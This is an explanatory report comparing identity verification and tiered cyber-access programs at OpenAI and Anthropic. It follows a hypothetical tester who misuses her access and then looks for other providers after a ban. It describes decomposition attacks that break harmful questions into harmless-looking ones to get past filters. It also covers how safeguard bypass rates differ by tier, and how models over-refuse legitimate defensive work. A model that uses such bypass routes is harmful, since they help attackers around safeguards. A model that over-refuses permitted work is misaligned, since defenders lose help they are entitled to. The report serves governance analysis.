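# Common Standards for Customer Identity Verification and Tiered Access Across Frontier AI Providers

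## What are customer verification and tiered access, and why do AI providers use them?

Customer verification means establishing who a customer is before or during access to a service. Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access through chat applications and through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Since 2025, such companies have begun to ask some customers for a passport or a company registration number. They have also set up trusted-access programs, in which a provider relaxes its safeguards in one field, such as cybersecurity or biology, for approved customers. Many of these programs have several access tiers, each with its own permitted work, eligibility rules and security duties.

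A provider that runs such a program has to determine who a customer is, what that customer may do, and whether the customer's later conduct fits what they declared. A valid passport establishes only the customer's identity. It doesn't settle the other two questions, since many criminals have valid passports.

The template for customer verification comes from banking. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, banks identify each customer, assess the customer's risk and monitor the account, mainly to catch money laundering and terrorist financing. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, has outlined the same sequence for an AI company. The company would check an ID or a photograph, ask about the intended use, draw up a risk profile that defines which activity would look suspicious, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and report suspicious activity to law enforcement. In discussions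 of AI, "KYC" often refers only to the first step, the ID check.

### From sign-up to a ban

Suppose a developer named Mara runs a two-person company that tests hospital networks for weaknesses. She opens an account with an email address and a payment card, so the provider knows little more than that someone can read that mailbox and pay. The general models help her review code. But when she asks for a working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system) to test whether a hospital's server is open to attack, the safeguards block the request, so she applies for trusted access.

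The provider starts with identity proofing, which links Mara's account to a real person. She photographs her passport and takes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure, which an outside firm, Persona, runs for the company. The procedure accepts only physical documents, not scans, photocopies or digital IDs. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organization, so a single willing passport holder cannot vouch for dozens of accounts.

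Identity proofing usually happens once, while authentication happens at each login to check that the person signing in is the one who was verified. If a password were enough to sign in, a thief who had Mara's would inherit her verified status. OpenAI therefore requires individuals in its cyber program to register a physical security key, a small device they need at hand to sign in. Mara could still give a friend both the key and her account.

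Because Mara wants access for her company, the provider also needs business verification, which checks that the company exists, who controls it, and whether she may act for it. She supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and the provider may compare these with official business or tax records. Criminals can register companies too, so proof that a company exists is not enough to show that it is trustworthy. For access to offensive security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also asks small testing firms for a track record, including a company registration at least a year old.

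The provider must still decide what Mara may do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates a "user policy", which covers vetting identity and trustworthiness, from a "use case policy", which sets out the purposes that justify access to a model with dangerous capabilities. The paper compares the review of purposes to the review by university bodies that must approve a protocol before researchers start work with both beneficial and harmful uses. Mara files a statement of intended use, saying that she will test hospital systems with the hospitals' written permission. The provider then places her in a tier that covers authorized testing.

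The provider then monitors whether her conduct matches that statement. Classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by apparent risk, flag suspicious activity that staff can then review. Staff can only review data the provider has kept, so Anthropic generally requires data retention in its cyber program, though some organizations are exempt. Customers with confidential work may find this requirement harder to accept than showing a passport.

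Mara uses the model against the network of a clinic that never hired her. The flags accumulate, a reviewer finds no authorization, and the provider revokes her access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw program access, and can also ban the account, in which case the customer may appeal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that verification makes revocation more effective. If the provider knows a banned user only by an email address, the user can come back under a new one, but a user whose passport is on file has to defeat the identity check first. This barrier exists only at the provider that has the file.

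### Why the text of a request is not enough

Mara's request for an exploit can match, word for word, one from a criminal preparing a ransomware attack. Such work is dual-use, meaning that it serves both protection and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in fixing the code or breaking into a system. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy forbids dual-use activity when the user has malicious intent, lacks authorization or exceeds it, and a user can hide all of these when writing a request.

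*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the problem with a biology question: what features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognize? A vaccine researcher has good reason to ask this, but so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. A filter that has only the text to go on must refuse both people or answer both. Refusing blocks the researcher (an over-refusal), while answering helps the attacker (an under-refusal). Answering also allows decomposition attacks, in which the attacker breaks a plainly harmful question into mundane ones that the filter lets through one at a time.

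A model can look for context in the conversation, but any user can type "I test security for a hospital", whether or not it is true. Wybitul therefore wants evidence from outside the chat. The provider would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, refuse requests in the doubtful ones by default, and give access to each for users who hold the matching credential. A commercial ID check might be enough for material of moderate risk, and a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens might give access to the most sensitive category.

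Verification is easiest to justify for requests that providers already refuse. Legitimate users would lose nothing, because they could still accept the refusal or complete a check to get an answer. For questions that models now answer freely, verification would add a step for every honest user. Wybitul thinks this burden is tolerable in pathogen biology, because even a crude rule requiring verification for every pathogen question would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries, and an ID check costs under $2 per user.

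These figures describe a design that nobody had tested. The claim that safety need not suffer also assumes that providers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. Identity is only indirect evidence of intent, and Mara attacked the clinic after passing every check. The ID check does give investigators an audit trail, and it gives customers a reason to think twice because the provider knows their names.

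Providers have a commercial reason to find an alternative to blanket refusal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, which makes the products less useful to people who would pay for them. Better filters could also reduce these refusals, but *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's announcement about its early-access program for defenders, called it a major challenge to make cyber safeguards both strong and precise enough, because the same skills can be used to help or to cause harm.

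*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which shows how much more help customers can get once approved. The requests involved advanced offensive techniques, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved customers can use, completed 95.0%. The test measured how often the models complied; it did not measure how well OpenAI chooses the customers.

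### From proposal to product

AI developers restricted access to models before they began verifying individual customers. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defense think tank RUSI, treats that release as a precedent for the access programs of 2026. Early proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI focused on model developers rather than users. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify clients who rent very large amounts of computing power, as developers of advanced models do. The scheme would not have covered people who later use those models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discussed authorizing certain users, such as certified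 cybersecurity experts, to access dual-use capabilities, but described such proposals as still hypothetical.

In April 2025 OpenAI announced Verified Organization, a process that asked organizations for a government-issued ID before they could use certain future models through the API (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*). The requirement applied to advanced models in general and had no tiers for particular kinds of work. OpenAI presented it as a way to reduce unsafe use (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested other likely motives, including shutting out developers from hostile countries, enforcing usage limits and protecting the models from intellectual property theft. These were informed guesses, but a provider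 may check identities for reasons that have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic, too, cites legal obligations alongside preventing abuse.

Trusted Access for Cyber followed on February 5, 2026. It combined automated identity checks for individuals with an invitation-only route to more permissive models for security teams. In April OpenAI added further tiers and put GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work, in the highest ones. OpenAI summed up its approach in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), writing that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

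OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement for biology the same month. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), dated April 16, announced a specialized research model for qualified enterprise customers in the United States only. On September 11, OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide. Also in April, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and, in some cases, a selfie. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users feared the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes, which Anthropic denies.

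OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their current cyber tiers later in the year. On August 10, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, mainly for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorized offensive testing and vulnerability research. On October 6, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three. It reviews the highest level together with the US government.

### Separate decisions, and how far providers could join them

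Each company wrote these rules for itself. RUSI calls the resulting standards fragmented and ad hoc, and asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are wrongly denied access. Even within one company, an approval does not always carry over. OpenAI warns that approval for one product or organization does not necessarily cover another, and at Anthropic a customer with two organizations has to apply twice.

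So the day after her ban, Mara can go to a second provider with the same genuine passport, the same real company's registration number and a plausible statement of purpose. The second provider has no routine way of learning about the clinic. Anthropic, for example, says it keeps verification data between the customer, itself and its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires disclosure. This separation also affects an honest tester, who has to prove everything again at each provider. One provider may accept her and another refuse her on identical evidence, and because OpenAI gives no further details about individual verification decisions, she may never find out why.

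Aspen Digital, the technology program of the Aspen Institute, has argued for standardized, public criteria instead of ad hoc or preferential releases, beginning with who is eligible. Publishing the criteria would make providers' rules easier to compare, but would not by itself make providers adopt the same ones. Providers could cooperate more closely through a common minimum standard, mutual recognition or shared decisions. These options would have quite different effects on Mara and the honest tester.

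A common floor is a minimum set of checks that every provider applies, while each still decides its own cases. Providers might agree, for example, to require a government ID, a live selfie and a hardware key for access to a cyber tier. This would address the provider that barely checks its customers, but it would not keep Mara out, because her passport is genuine and she would pass again.

Under mutual recognition, one provider accepts another's verification or approval of a customer. Accepting a verification is a fairly modest step, because the second provider relies on the first only to confirm Mara's identity. If it accepts an approval, it also relies on the first provider's judgment that she can be trusted with offensive tools. Either would spare an honest tester from repeating some checks. But the first provider's mistakes would carry over to the second, and Mara could keep using a withdrawn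 approval unless the second provider hears of the withdrawal promptly.

With shared decisions, a decision about a customer counts at more than one provider. In a loose version, several providers share a list of banned customers, which each can consult before making its own decision. In a strict version, a joint body would approve or exclude customers for all of them. Mara's ban could then follow her to other providers, but so could a mistaken ban on an innocent customer. This makes the evidence behind each ban, and the chance to appeal, far more important than when one company acts alone. A shared ban list also requires some agreement about identity checks. If the first provider recorded Mara's passport and the second asks only for an email address, the second can't match her to the list.

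## What do the main providers check before they sell general access?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires every customer to show ID. They usually check ID after sign-up, when a customer wants a particular feature or the provider becomes suspicious. Their rules differ, so the same person may have to show ID at one company but not the other.

### OpenAI's organization verification

OpenAI first checks API customers by verifying a phone number when a new account creates its first API key (the secret code that a customer's software sends with each request). According to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, each number can pass this check at most three times, so twenty accounts require seven numbers. A person who deletes a ChatGPT account can sign up again with the same number after 30 days, unless OpenAI had disabled the account for a violation. OpenAI therefore seems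 to keep the numbers of people it has banned, but they can get around this by using a new SIM card.

OpenAI requires organization verification only for certain products and features. The customer starts from a prompt in the account or a notice from OpenAI. Depending on the product, OpenAI then asks for business verification, identity verification or both. Advertisers, for example, need only the business check. Besides company details like those Mara supplied, the business check can include questions about the organization's activities or intended use of OpenAI, and screening for compliance problems or other risks.

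OpenAI's identity check is much like the one Mara went through. It requires an ID from a supported country, and a selfie if OpenAI asks for one. OpenAI accepts passports, driver's licenses and national ID cards, as well as residence permits and employment authorization cards. When the check launched in April 2025, a user described the steps in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The user had to add a payment card despite having prepaid credits, then go to the website of Persona, the same outside firm that Anthropic uses, and take the pictures with a camera instead of uploading a file.

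The launch rules also included a limit aimed at people with many accounts. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Someone with a single passport would have needed 1,710 days, or more than four and a half years, to verify twenty organizations, and verifying all twenty at once would have required twenty IDs. The limit was a much smaller obstacle for a banned customer who wanted just one new organization, who only had to wait out the 90 days unless OpenAI also kept a record of the banned ID.

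The current rule is stricter. It allows one account or organization per person and no longer mentions 90 days. OpenAI warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. Waiting 90 days is therefore no longer an option, at least for people who use their own names. The rule also affects honest people who run several companies, a problem the forum user had already raised about the 90-day limit. Forrester saw an advantage in tying each developer to one organization, because it makes organizations easier to vet.

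The restrictions on unverified customers have changed over time. In 2025, *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*, another forum thread, quoted OpenAI's rules for o3, then one of its newest reasoning models. Customers in the two highest usage tiers, which depend mainly on spending, could generally use the model without showing ID, while those in the three lower tiers could get access by verifying. According to a user in the launch thread, however, unverified customers in the top two tiers could not see summaries of the model's reasoning, and no unverified customer could use OpenAI's new image model.

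Both restrictions still exist in some form. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says developers may need to verify before getting reasoning summaries from the latest models, and its *Image generation* has a similar notice for image models. OpenAI says both requirements are meant to support safe or responsible use. Reasoning summaries could also help a competitor train its own model, so withholding them fits the concern about intellectual property theft. IT Brew cited a Bloomberg report that people thought to be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had extracted large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

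A customer who fails OpenAI's check keeps their existing access. Staff cannot override the result, and OpenAI offers a retry or an appeal only in some cases, which it explains in the notice to the customer. ryanlldridge, a user on the developer forum, mistakenly submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID. The organization's status changed to "Identity rejected", and verification was no longer available to it. Someone with a forged passport could be refused in the same way and would also keep their existing access.

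Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that restricting access to the API gives "a false sense of security". She pointed out that OpenAI verifies the organization, not each person who uses the organization's account. She wanted providers and their business customers to watch for unusual behavior as well.

### Anthropic's selective checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* called Claude the first major AI chatbot to do so and said ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had no such requirement. The contrast with ChatGPT is now less sharp, because OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for a government ID to make sure they are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions.

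Anthropic says it checks identity when a user tries to access certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, and as part of other safety and compliance measures. It doesn't name the capabilities, which may make the check harder for a bad actor to plan around, but also means an honest customer can't tell in advance which work will require ID. Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licenses and national ID cards from most countries. A user whose photo is blurry gets several attempts and can then contact the company through a form, which is more forgiving than OpenAI's process.

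Anthropic then wrote these checks into a new privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* quotes the main sentence, "In certain circumstances, we may ask you to verify your age or identity", and notes that Anthropic does not explain what those circumstances are. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the verification data can include templates of facial geometry, which are measurements that software uses to compare faces.

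Anthropic said the check would let users whose accounts it had flagged for possible fraud show ID and appeal instead of losing their accounts, as *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) reported. Techzine suggested another motive. The US government had just blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, and ID checks might help the company make them available again. If that guess is right, the check concerns users' nationality as much as fraud.

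Anthropic's new policy applies only to its consumer plans (Claude Free, Pro and Max), not to Team, Enterprise or the Developer Platform, where API customers buy access. Business customers may still face checks under their own terms, as applicants to the Cyber Verification Program do. OpenAI's published rules describe its checks on API organizations in detail, while Anthropic's new policy is about individuals using the chat application.

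Anthropic says it may still ban a verified user for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaking its terms of service, opening the account in an unsupported location, or being under 18. A banned user can log in to the closed account and fill in an appeal form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team can then investigate the ban.

### Countries and owners

Both companies also exclude customers by location. OpenAI supports its API only in the countries and territories on a published list, which omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela. OpenAI may block anyone who uses the API from an unsupported place or offers access to it there. It also blocks users who pay for ChatGPT with a card or account from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

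Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from unsupported regions were getting around location rules by setting up subsidiaries elsewhere. It extends Anthropic's ban to customers controlled by owners in those regions, wherever the customers operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region.

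Anthropic's rule excludes a software company in Singapore if a firm headquartered in Beijing owns 60% of it, even if the company's address and registration number are genuine and its director has a Singaporean passport. The rule still applies if the Beijing firm holds its stake through a holding company in a third country. A 45% stake falls below the threshold, but it could also count if it gave the Beijing firm control, because Anthropic prohibits control through ownership in general.

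An ID check cannot reveal who owns a customer. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to trace the customer's shareholders, and those shareholders' own shareholders, through company records that may be out of date or closed to the public. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how it does this, or how much it relies on customers to declare their owners truthfully.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. Laws in authoritarian countries can force companies from those countries to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when the companies operate abroad. These companies could also use Claude for distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the rule could affect large Chinese firms such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

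Under the rule, Anthropic began looking at a customer's owners as well as its address. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were already unable to use its commercial services, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore overstated what was new when it described the rule as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

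### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

A provider can rewrite a help page at any time, as the disappearance of the 90-day limit shows. A company could commit more firmly to KYC checks in its safety framework, a published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

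These scores cover risk management as a whole, so they don't rank the companies' identity checks. For important actions, most companies' frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and they tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. A KYC promise worded this way wouldn't specify which customers the company checks or what happens to those who fail. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow one provider to relax its customer checks because a rival has done so.

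The law may discourage precise promises. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to verify every API customer than a promise to carry out appropriate checks.

### What a banned customer could use

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | Certain products, models and features; occasional eligibility checks | Certain capabilities; routine integrity checks; accounts flagged for possible fraud |
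| Accepted IDs | Passport, driver's license, state or national ID, residence permit, employment authorization card | Passport, driver's license, state or national ID |
| What the unverified may lose | Image models and reasoning summaries, among other things; existing access continues | Capabilities that Anthropic does not name |
| Limit per person | One verified account or organization | None stated on its verification page |
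| Excluded places | Everywhere not on its list, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Unsupported regions, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Ownership rule | No threshold stated on its verification page | Bars companies more than 50% owned from unsupported regions |
| After a failed check | No manual override; retry or appeal only in some cases | Several attempts, then a contact form |

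If Anthropic banned Mara, she could still open an ordinary API account at OpenAI without showing ID. She might not get image models or reasoning summaries, but she would have little need for images when looking for flaws in a clinic's software. To get the full set of features, she could submit her passport. OpenAI's limit of one account per person would not stop her, because she has never verified an account there.

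If OpenAI had banned her instead, she could take out a Claude subscription and might never see a verification prompt.

Anthropic bars the Singapore company because of its owner, but OpenAI might accept it because Singapore is on its list of supported countries. OpenAI's risk screening could still detect the Beijing shareholder, but customers cannot tell from the verification page whether OpenAI checks for such shareholders.

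Mara could also try Google, since Gemini required no comparable ID check in April 2026, according to Help Net Security. Her other options include Meta, xAI, Mistral or a Chinese developer that sells abroad. We would need to compare their sign-up rules too to know which provider a banned customer could join most easily.

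## How do the trusted-access programs for cybersecurity differ?

An ordinary account is of limited use for offensive security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that the safeguards on its general models block most cyber work. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the offensive requests. So if one provider bans Mara, she needs to get into another provider's trusted-access program.

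OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Anthropic formed it by merging an earlier program of the same name with Project Glasswing. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing gave organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest family of models for cybersecurity, while the earlier verification program loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models.

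Both companies separate defensive work, such as analyzing malware or responding to a break-in, from offensive work that the target's owner has authorized. The offensive work includes penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system, and red teaming, in which a team simulates a whole attack to test the defenders' response.

### What each tier permits

OpenAI and Anthropic set these limits:

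| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Sorting and checking reported flaws, secure code review, malware analysis, attack detection, incident response, testing of patches | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies, governments | No limit stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | Organizations; a few individuals have access as an exception | No limit stated |
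| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, sorting and validating reported flaws | Individuals and organizations | No default limit; individual access covers one person |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, development of exploits and other offensive tools | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | Up to 25 |

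A cap on users limits how many accounts an attacker could steal or an employee could lend to a friend. In its API console, Anthropic counts every administrator toward the cap. An organization that exceeds the cap loses program access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

The lower tiers allow very little offensive work. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of the offensive requests with Blue access, barely more than without that access. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that each require a multistage cyber operation, and made five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the tester had no program access. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded.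 Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

These scores are not comparable, because OpenAI measured how often a model answers a request and Anthropic measured how often it finishes an operation. But at both companies, the biggest increase is between the defensive tier and the offensive one. Neither test measured how often the lower tier blocks malware analysis or incident response, the work most of its customers want it for.

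System-level safeguards outside the model may block a request, or the model may refuse it because of its training. OpenAI's Blue tier loosens the system-level safeguards, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses most offensive cybersecurity requests. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model for the Red tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. In one OpenAI example, a user asks for a macOS program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older Red-tier model. Anthropic offers the same models in all three of its tiers and loosens the safeguards around them at higher tiers.

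The two companies therefore give newly approved defenders different access. Anthropic includes its most capable models, such as Claude Mythos 5.1, in every tier. OpenAI's Blue customers meet fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reported that some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers, and remove its guardrails.

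The companies also use different criteria for their highest tier. Anthropic bases its tier, Specialized Access, on the target, and reserves it for teams that attack systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer networks. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and list the tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Operating a power grid does not by itself qualify a company. Anthropic sets no target date for its joint reviews with the US government. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new approval for the models they already use.

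At OpenAI, the need for special approval depends on the model. Every organization with Red access may use GPT-5.6-Cyber. On November 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a stronger model of the same name, which Red organizations need separate approval to use. A grid operator's testers might therefore need special approval from Anthropic because of what they attack, and from OpenAI because of the model they want to use.

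### What applicants have to prove

The two identity checks for individuals are very similar. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that OpenAI also considers signals of trust such as the state of the applicant's device.

An organization applies to OpenAI by filling in a form. Persona then emails the contact person to complete the business verification, and OpenAI decides whether the organization is eligible and suitable, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains. OpenAI may ask about the organization's security capabilities and planned work. It also considers whether the applicant can strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, which is hard to prove with a document. OpenAI's help pages don't list the certificates, accreditations or past work that would satisfy a reviewer.

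Anthropic asks Defense applicants for little more: identity or business verification, a description of their security work, and acceptance of the terms. For Red Team Access, however, Anthropic publishes a detailed list. An established testing firm needs one of four proofs in its own name:

- a recent credit for a CVE, which is an entry in the public catalog of known software flaws
- the right to assign CVE numbers
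- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST

A smaller firm with none of these must instead have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and supply a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months.

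An in-house red team has to show that its organization runs a real security program. It can do this with a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for managing information security), the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. The team also has to name its lead, give its approximate headcount, and supply certifications, public work, or a redacted test report. Government red teams have to provide the same team details but don't need to prove that they have a security program.

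Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or the certificate issuer's website. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A fraudster who knows which sources are accepted would still have to get into a registry run by someone else.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit testing to systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI requires explicit authorization for any system that the customer doesn't own or operate. Neither company's published rules require customers to submit a permission letter before each test. The provider relies on the customer's word and can hold the customer responsible later if it was false.

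### Account security

OpenAI's strictest published login rules apply to individuals. They must use a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard and keeps the login credential on the key. A passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not count, because someone could copy or sync it to another device. OpenAI first gave existing individual users until September 1, 2026, to comply. Its latest published deadline is October 1, 2026.

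Registering the key is part of a setting called Advanced Account Security, which also turns off password login and login codes sent by email or text. Users who lose all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently. Users who switch the setting off lose their Daybreak approval, and switching it back on does not restore access. They have to verify their identity again and reapply, and they may be refused.

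OpenAI has different rules for organizations, which must use single sign-on (one company-managed login for many services) wherever they use Red. By default, they can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from network addresses they have registered, so a stolen API key would be of little use from any other address.

Anthropic raises its requirements with each tier. For Defense Access, organizations must use multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password, and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense customers will need phishing-resistant authentication, which a fake login page cannot capture, and Anthropic will no longer accept static or long-lived API keys. It recommends that customers move to Workload Identity Federation, which gives their software short-lived credentials.

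Red Team Access requires organizations to use phishing-resistant authentication and accounts on their own domain, control devices and outgoing network connections, and run background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic's instructions for Red Team customers conflict on API keys. The application requirements allow keys that the customer replaces weekly, but the setup steps for the API console include turning keys off.

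Anthropic asks the organization to attest that it has each of these controls. An applicant could therefore claim background checks it never ran, unless Anthropic investigates further.

### Stored data and removal

Anthropic's data retention rule covers all three tiers, but organizations that already have an exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos may use the program without retention for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, under an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

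Joining OpenAI's Daybreak does not give a customer zero data retention, but an organization that already has it keeps it if the arrangement covers the project it will use. API projects with zero data retention generally also need an additional setup, Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber. Keeping zero data retention might make it easier for a company with secret client data to join Daybreak, but OpenAI may then have fewer records to examine if something goes wrong.

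Both companies keep wide discretion to remove customers. Anthropic may remove a customer who breaks its policies or uses the program to serve clients without approval. In every tier, it prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

OpenAI's participant terms from August 9, the day before Blue and Red launched, go further. They let OpenAI suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for the safety, security or integrity of its services or its business. Giving false information on the application form, or failing to report that the information has changed, counts as a material breach. Customers must report suspected misuse of their credentials immediately. If someone uses those credentials in violation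 of the terms and a third party sues, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, so a two-person testing firm could have more trouble paying such a claim than a bank.

Customers can also lose access through no fault of their own. For example, OpenAI removed some Blue users after a technical error in its verification process.

### Three applicants

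Jonas works alone and earns his living from bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws in their products. Anthropic lets individual bug bounty hunters apply for Defense Access, even on its Pro plan, and counts independent bounty research as internal use. Jonas shows his ID, describes his work and can hope for an answer in two days. At OpenAI, he has to pay for an eligible plan and set up his hardware key before he can start the ID check. If OpenAI approves him, he gets Blue. He can't apply for the offensive tier at either company, however good his record is.

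Jonas will probably have trouble with the exploit. He may need to prove that a flaw is real to claim a reward, and the obvious proof is a short working exploit. Anthropic places vulnerability validation in its Defense tier and exploit development in its Red Team tier. OpenAI reserves both exploit validation and exploit development for Red. Jonas might therefore get help with his proof from Anthropic and a refusal from OpenAI, but it's unclear from the published descriptions which tier covers a few lines of proof-of-concept code.

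It is also unclear whether a beginner could join Anthropic's program. Help Net Security described eligible researchers as people with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's own instructions for individuals set no minimum.

Before she attacks the clinic, Mara applies for access on behalf of her two-person firm, which has no public credit for finding a vulnerability. Under Anthropic's conditions for smaller firms, both she and her colleague need an offensive security certification. If her colleague has none, a recent CVE credit or a testing accreditation in the firm's name would meet the requirement instead. The firm also has to attest to background checks and network controls that a company of two may never have set up.

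Even then, Red Team approval would not cover Mara's work for hospitals. She needs a second approval, for a managed service, in which her staff operate Claude, review the results, and give the client only the finished work. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand is causing delays, and managed-service applications in about one week. If she qualifies for Defense Access, she gets it while she waits.

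OpenAI might accept Mara's firm on less evidence or might not accept it at all. Its help pages mention no minimum company age or number of certified testers, and they list penetration testing among the uses of Red. But OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which fairly describes what Mara sells. It refers customers who do such work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. Specialist companies do take part in some form, since OpenAI's August announcement quotes SpecterOps's chief technology officer on his firm's use of GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI may intend the exclusion only for firms that give their clients access to the model, but Mara would have to ask to find out.

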